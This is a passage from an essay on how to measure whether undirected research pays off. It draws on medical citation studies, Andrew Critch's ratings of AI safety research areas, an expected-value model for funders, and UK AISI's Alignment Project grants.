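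One study replaced an earlier method with one that another team could repeat. It started with recent articles on five advances and selected the 5 percent of cited works that those articles cited most often. It then repeated this step with the selected works' own citations until it had four generations of research, going back about 17 years. Between 2 and 21 percent of the research was basic, depending on the advance.

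Grant and colleagues rightly warn against reading too much into these figures. Doctors mostly cite other doctors, and they stop citing a discovery once it is in the textbooks, so counting citations probably understates the role of basic research. Grant and colleagues also defined "basic" differently from Comroe and Dripps. The gap between 62 percent and 2 to 21 percent mostly shows how much the answer depends on the method.

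### Following promises forward

The study of 101 promising articles from 1979 to 1983 avoids the problem of deciding what an advance depended on. The researchers began with the promises and waited. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2003), they report how many of the technologies had reached each stage by October 2002:

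| Stage | Technologies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favorable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| In extensive use | 1 | 1% |

The success rate ranges from 1 to 27 percent, depending on which stage counts as success. The study also suggests that 10 to 12 years is a sensible deadline in medicine, because technologies that had not led to a published human study by then were unlikely to do so later.

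The best predictor of a human trial was whether a company took part in the original research. If one of the researchers worked in industry, testing in people came about eight times as fast, with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 19 times. This may mean that companies are good at turning discoveries into treatments, or that they join work that is already close to a product. Ioannidis suggests in *Materializing research promises* (2004) that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start and seldom pick up independent work.

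Ioannidis suggests that the success rate may have been low because the original claims were often premature. Biologists of the time studied one or a few pathways in diseases that involve dozens or hundreds of genes. Many researchers would instead blame the people who were supposed to turn discoveries into treatments. Similarly, when a machine learning method doesn't help safety, either the method was never good enough or nobody did the work of applying it.

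This kind of study includes only articles that promised a medical use, so it would miss a discovery that promised nothing and led to a drug 20 years later. The 1 to 27 percent is therefore the rate at which promising research works out as hoped. It leaves out unexpected payoffs, which are what defenders of curiosity-driven research mainly care about.

### Why the two directions disagree

Undirected research looks essential when we trace successes back to their origins, but unlikely to pay off when we follow it forward. Successes can depend on undirected research even if most of it never leads to one.

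Suppose there are 10,000 undirected projects, of which 1 percent contribute to an advance, and 1,000 directed projects, of which 5 percent do. That gives 100 contributions from undirected research and 50 from directed research. Someone who traces the advances back will find that two-thirds of the contributions came from undirected research. They would have to follow all the projects forward to find that 99 percent of the undirected ones contributed nothing and that a directed project was five times as likely to contribute.

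In symbols, the historian measures P(undirected | success) and the funder needs P(success | undirected). The two are related by

P(success | undirected) = P(undirected | success) × P(success) / P(undirected).

To work out how often undirected research succeeds from the share of successes that came from it, you have to know how much undirected research there was and how often research of any kind succeeds. Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps all started from successes, so a funder can't decide where the next dollar should go from their percentages alone. Those percentages are better evidence about what would happen if undirected research stopped altogether.

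Jonathan Grant, who led the attempt to repeat the 1976 study, also worked on a companion report published at the same time, *From bench to bedside* (Hanney, Frame and colleagues, 2003). Because tracing backward had proved so difficult, the report tried out starting with research about two decades old and tracing its effects forward.

### A list written in advance

Machine learning has no equivalent of the 101 articles, but it does have lists that people wrote before they knew the results. The most useful is probably Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), which rates areas of AI research by how much contributing to them or learning from them might help prevent an existential catastrophe. Critch included only topics that "already [have] groups of people working on them and writing up their ...", so someone could follow up the work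 in each area.

Three of the areas show what scoring the list would involve.

Out-of-distribution robustness research, which Critch rated 1 out of 10, seems not to have paid off if we judge it by specialized algorithms such as invariant risk minimization. The verdict is less clear if we also count broader training data, which did make models more robust. We would not count it, since developers wanted broad data for other reasons and mostly did not think of themselves as working on robustness.

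Interpretability is close to a success, judging by Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, although by a strict standard it would not qualify until the company trusts them as a main defense. It is also hard to count this as a success for undirected research, because many people in the area were working on safety. If we score methods instead of areas, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders were failures at their main tasks.

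It is too early to judge whether fairness research, which studies how to stop algorithms from treating groups of people unjustly, has paid off. In 2020, Critch expected technical research to help mainly by preparing for what governments would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years, a period that ends in 2030 at the earliest. Judging the result will also require deciding whether a law against biased hiring software counts as work on existential safety.

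Depending on who scores them, one or none of these three areas counts as a hit. This result can't be used to estimate the hit rate, because we picked the three areas knowing roughly how they had turned out. A proper study would score every area on the list, using written rules and scorers who had not seen Critch's ratings.

A study could check whether the research areas Critch rated highly did better than the others, which may be more useful to know than the overall rate at which research pays off. If the highly rated areas did better, people can tell in advance which research will help, and it makes sense to ask researchers for a theory of change. If the ratings had no relation to the results, asking for one accomplishes little. The low rating for robustness fits its poor record, but one match is weak evidence. Critch rated the value of contributing to an area, so a low score could mean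 that he expected the work to fail or that he expected others to do it anyway.

Critch and David Krueger had published a longer list six months earlier, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. It explains how 29 research directions relate to existential risk, according to the announcement by CHAI (2020), the research center where Critch worked. Some of those may be proposals for future work rather than work already under way, so they would be harder to score.

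Lists this short give only rough answers. If all 29 directions were independent and every one missed, the hit rate could still be as high as 10 percent, because at that rate 29 misses would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). Both lists also include only topics that someone already thought relevant, so, like the medical study, they can miss research that proved useful unexpectedly. To find such research, someone would have to draw a random sample of old machine learning papers, whether or not they seemed relevant to safety, and trace what came of them. That sample would have to be much larger, since most papers in any field lead to little.

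### From a hit rate to a decision

Even an accurate hit rate would not settle how much undirected research to fund. Suppose there are fifty fields, each with a 5 percent chance of producing a hit. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

A 92 percent chance of success sounds like a strong case for funding all fifty. But the calculation leaves out what a hit is worth, what the fields cost and what would have happened without the money. A simple way to include these is

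expected gain per field = *p* × *V* × (1 − *a*) − *C*,

where *p* is the chance of a hit, *V* is its value, *a* is the chance that the hit would have happened anyway, and *C* is the cost.

Suppose each field costs 1 million dollars and none of the hits would have happened without the funding. If a hit is worth 30 million, each field returns 1.5 million on average, and funding them is a good idea. If a hit is worth 10 million, each field returns half a million on average and the funder can expect to lose money, although the chance of at least one hit is still 92 percent.

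For undirected machine learning research, the most important number may be *a*, the chance that a hit would have happened anyway, because companies and universities already pay for a great deal of this work for their own reasons. If *a* is 80 percent, the return on the 30-million-dollar hits falls from 1.5 million to 0.3 million dollars per field. A directed project that costs the same and has a 20 percent chance of a 10-million-dollar hit returns 1.8 million dollars if *a* is 10 percent.

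If an undirected hit is worth 200 million because it opens up a whole new way of working, undirected fields return 2 million each on average. That is more than the directed project returns, even though the hit rate is only a quarter as high. As Ngo's examples of Newton and Darwin suggest, a defender of curiosity-driven research can therefore accept a very low hit rate and argue that the rare successes are enormous. The studies of weapons and medicine don't settle this, because they mostly count successes without estimating how much each was worth.

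The 92 percent figure also holds only if the fields succeed or fail independently. If all fifty depend on the same mistaken idea about how networks learn, they may fail together. In the extreme case where they all succeed or all fail, the chance of at least one hit is only 5 percent. The expected number of hits is 2.5 in both cases, so dependence between fields matters most to a funder who needs one success and has little use for a second. Such a funder also gains little from funding more fields, since another fifty independent ones would raise the chance of at least one hit only from 92 to 99.4 percent.

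*V* can also be negative. A better method for choosing learning rates makes large models cheaper to train, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might consider that harmful.

### Outside fields with a theory of change

A funder can take an approach between undirected and directed research by inviting people from outside AI safety and then asking them how their ideas would help. The Alignment Project, UK AISI's funding program, did this in its first round.

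UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants "sharpen their theory of change" and improve their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed the full proposals. Sixty projects won grants, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The project's total funding has reached £27 million.

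In one of the funded projects, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. One of their topics is what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget, a choice people don't have.

Another project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, studies optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. With today's optimizers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach. Silverstein helped develop one whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training toward complex, aligned solutions instead of simple, misaligned ones. A predictable optimizer could interest people who don't care about safety, but the proposal includes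 a specific safety task that the optimizer might fail.

Under this arrangement, applicants give a theory of change fairly late, after they have brought an idea from their own field, and they get help with it. That answers part of Ngo's complaint, since nobody has to invent a story alone. But the staff had already screened every application for relevance. A proposal with no visible connection to alignment would probably not have reached the shortlist, so the round provides little evidence about fully undirected research.

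Researchers could use UK AISI's grant proposals to test whether experts can predict which projects will help. UK AISI has hundreds of proposals written before anyone knew the results, along with reviewers' judgments of the best ones. In ten years, someone could follow up the 60 projects that won grants and the 41 that were shortlisted but rejected. If the rejected projects went ahead with other money and did just as well, the reviewers' choices added little. If hardly any of them went ahead, the comparison would at least give a rough estimate of *a*, the chance that the work would have happened anyway.
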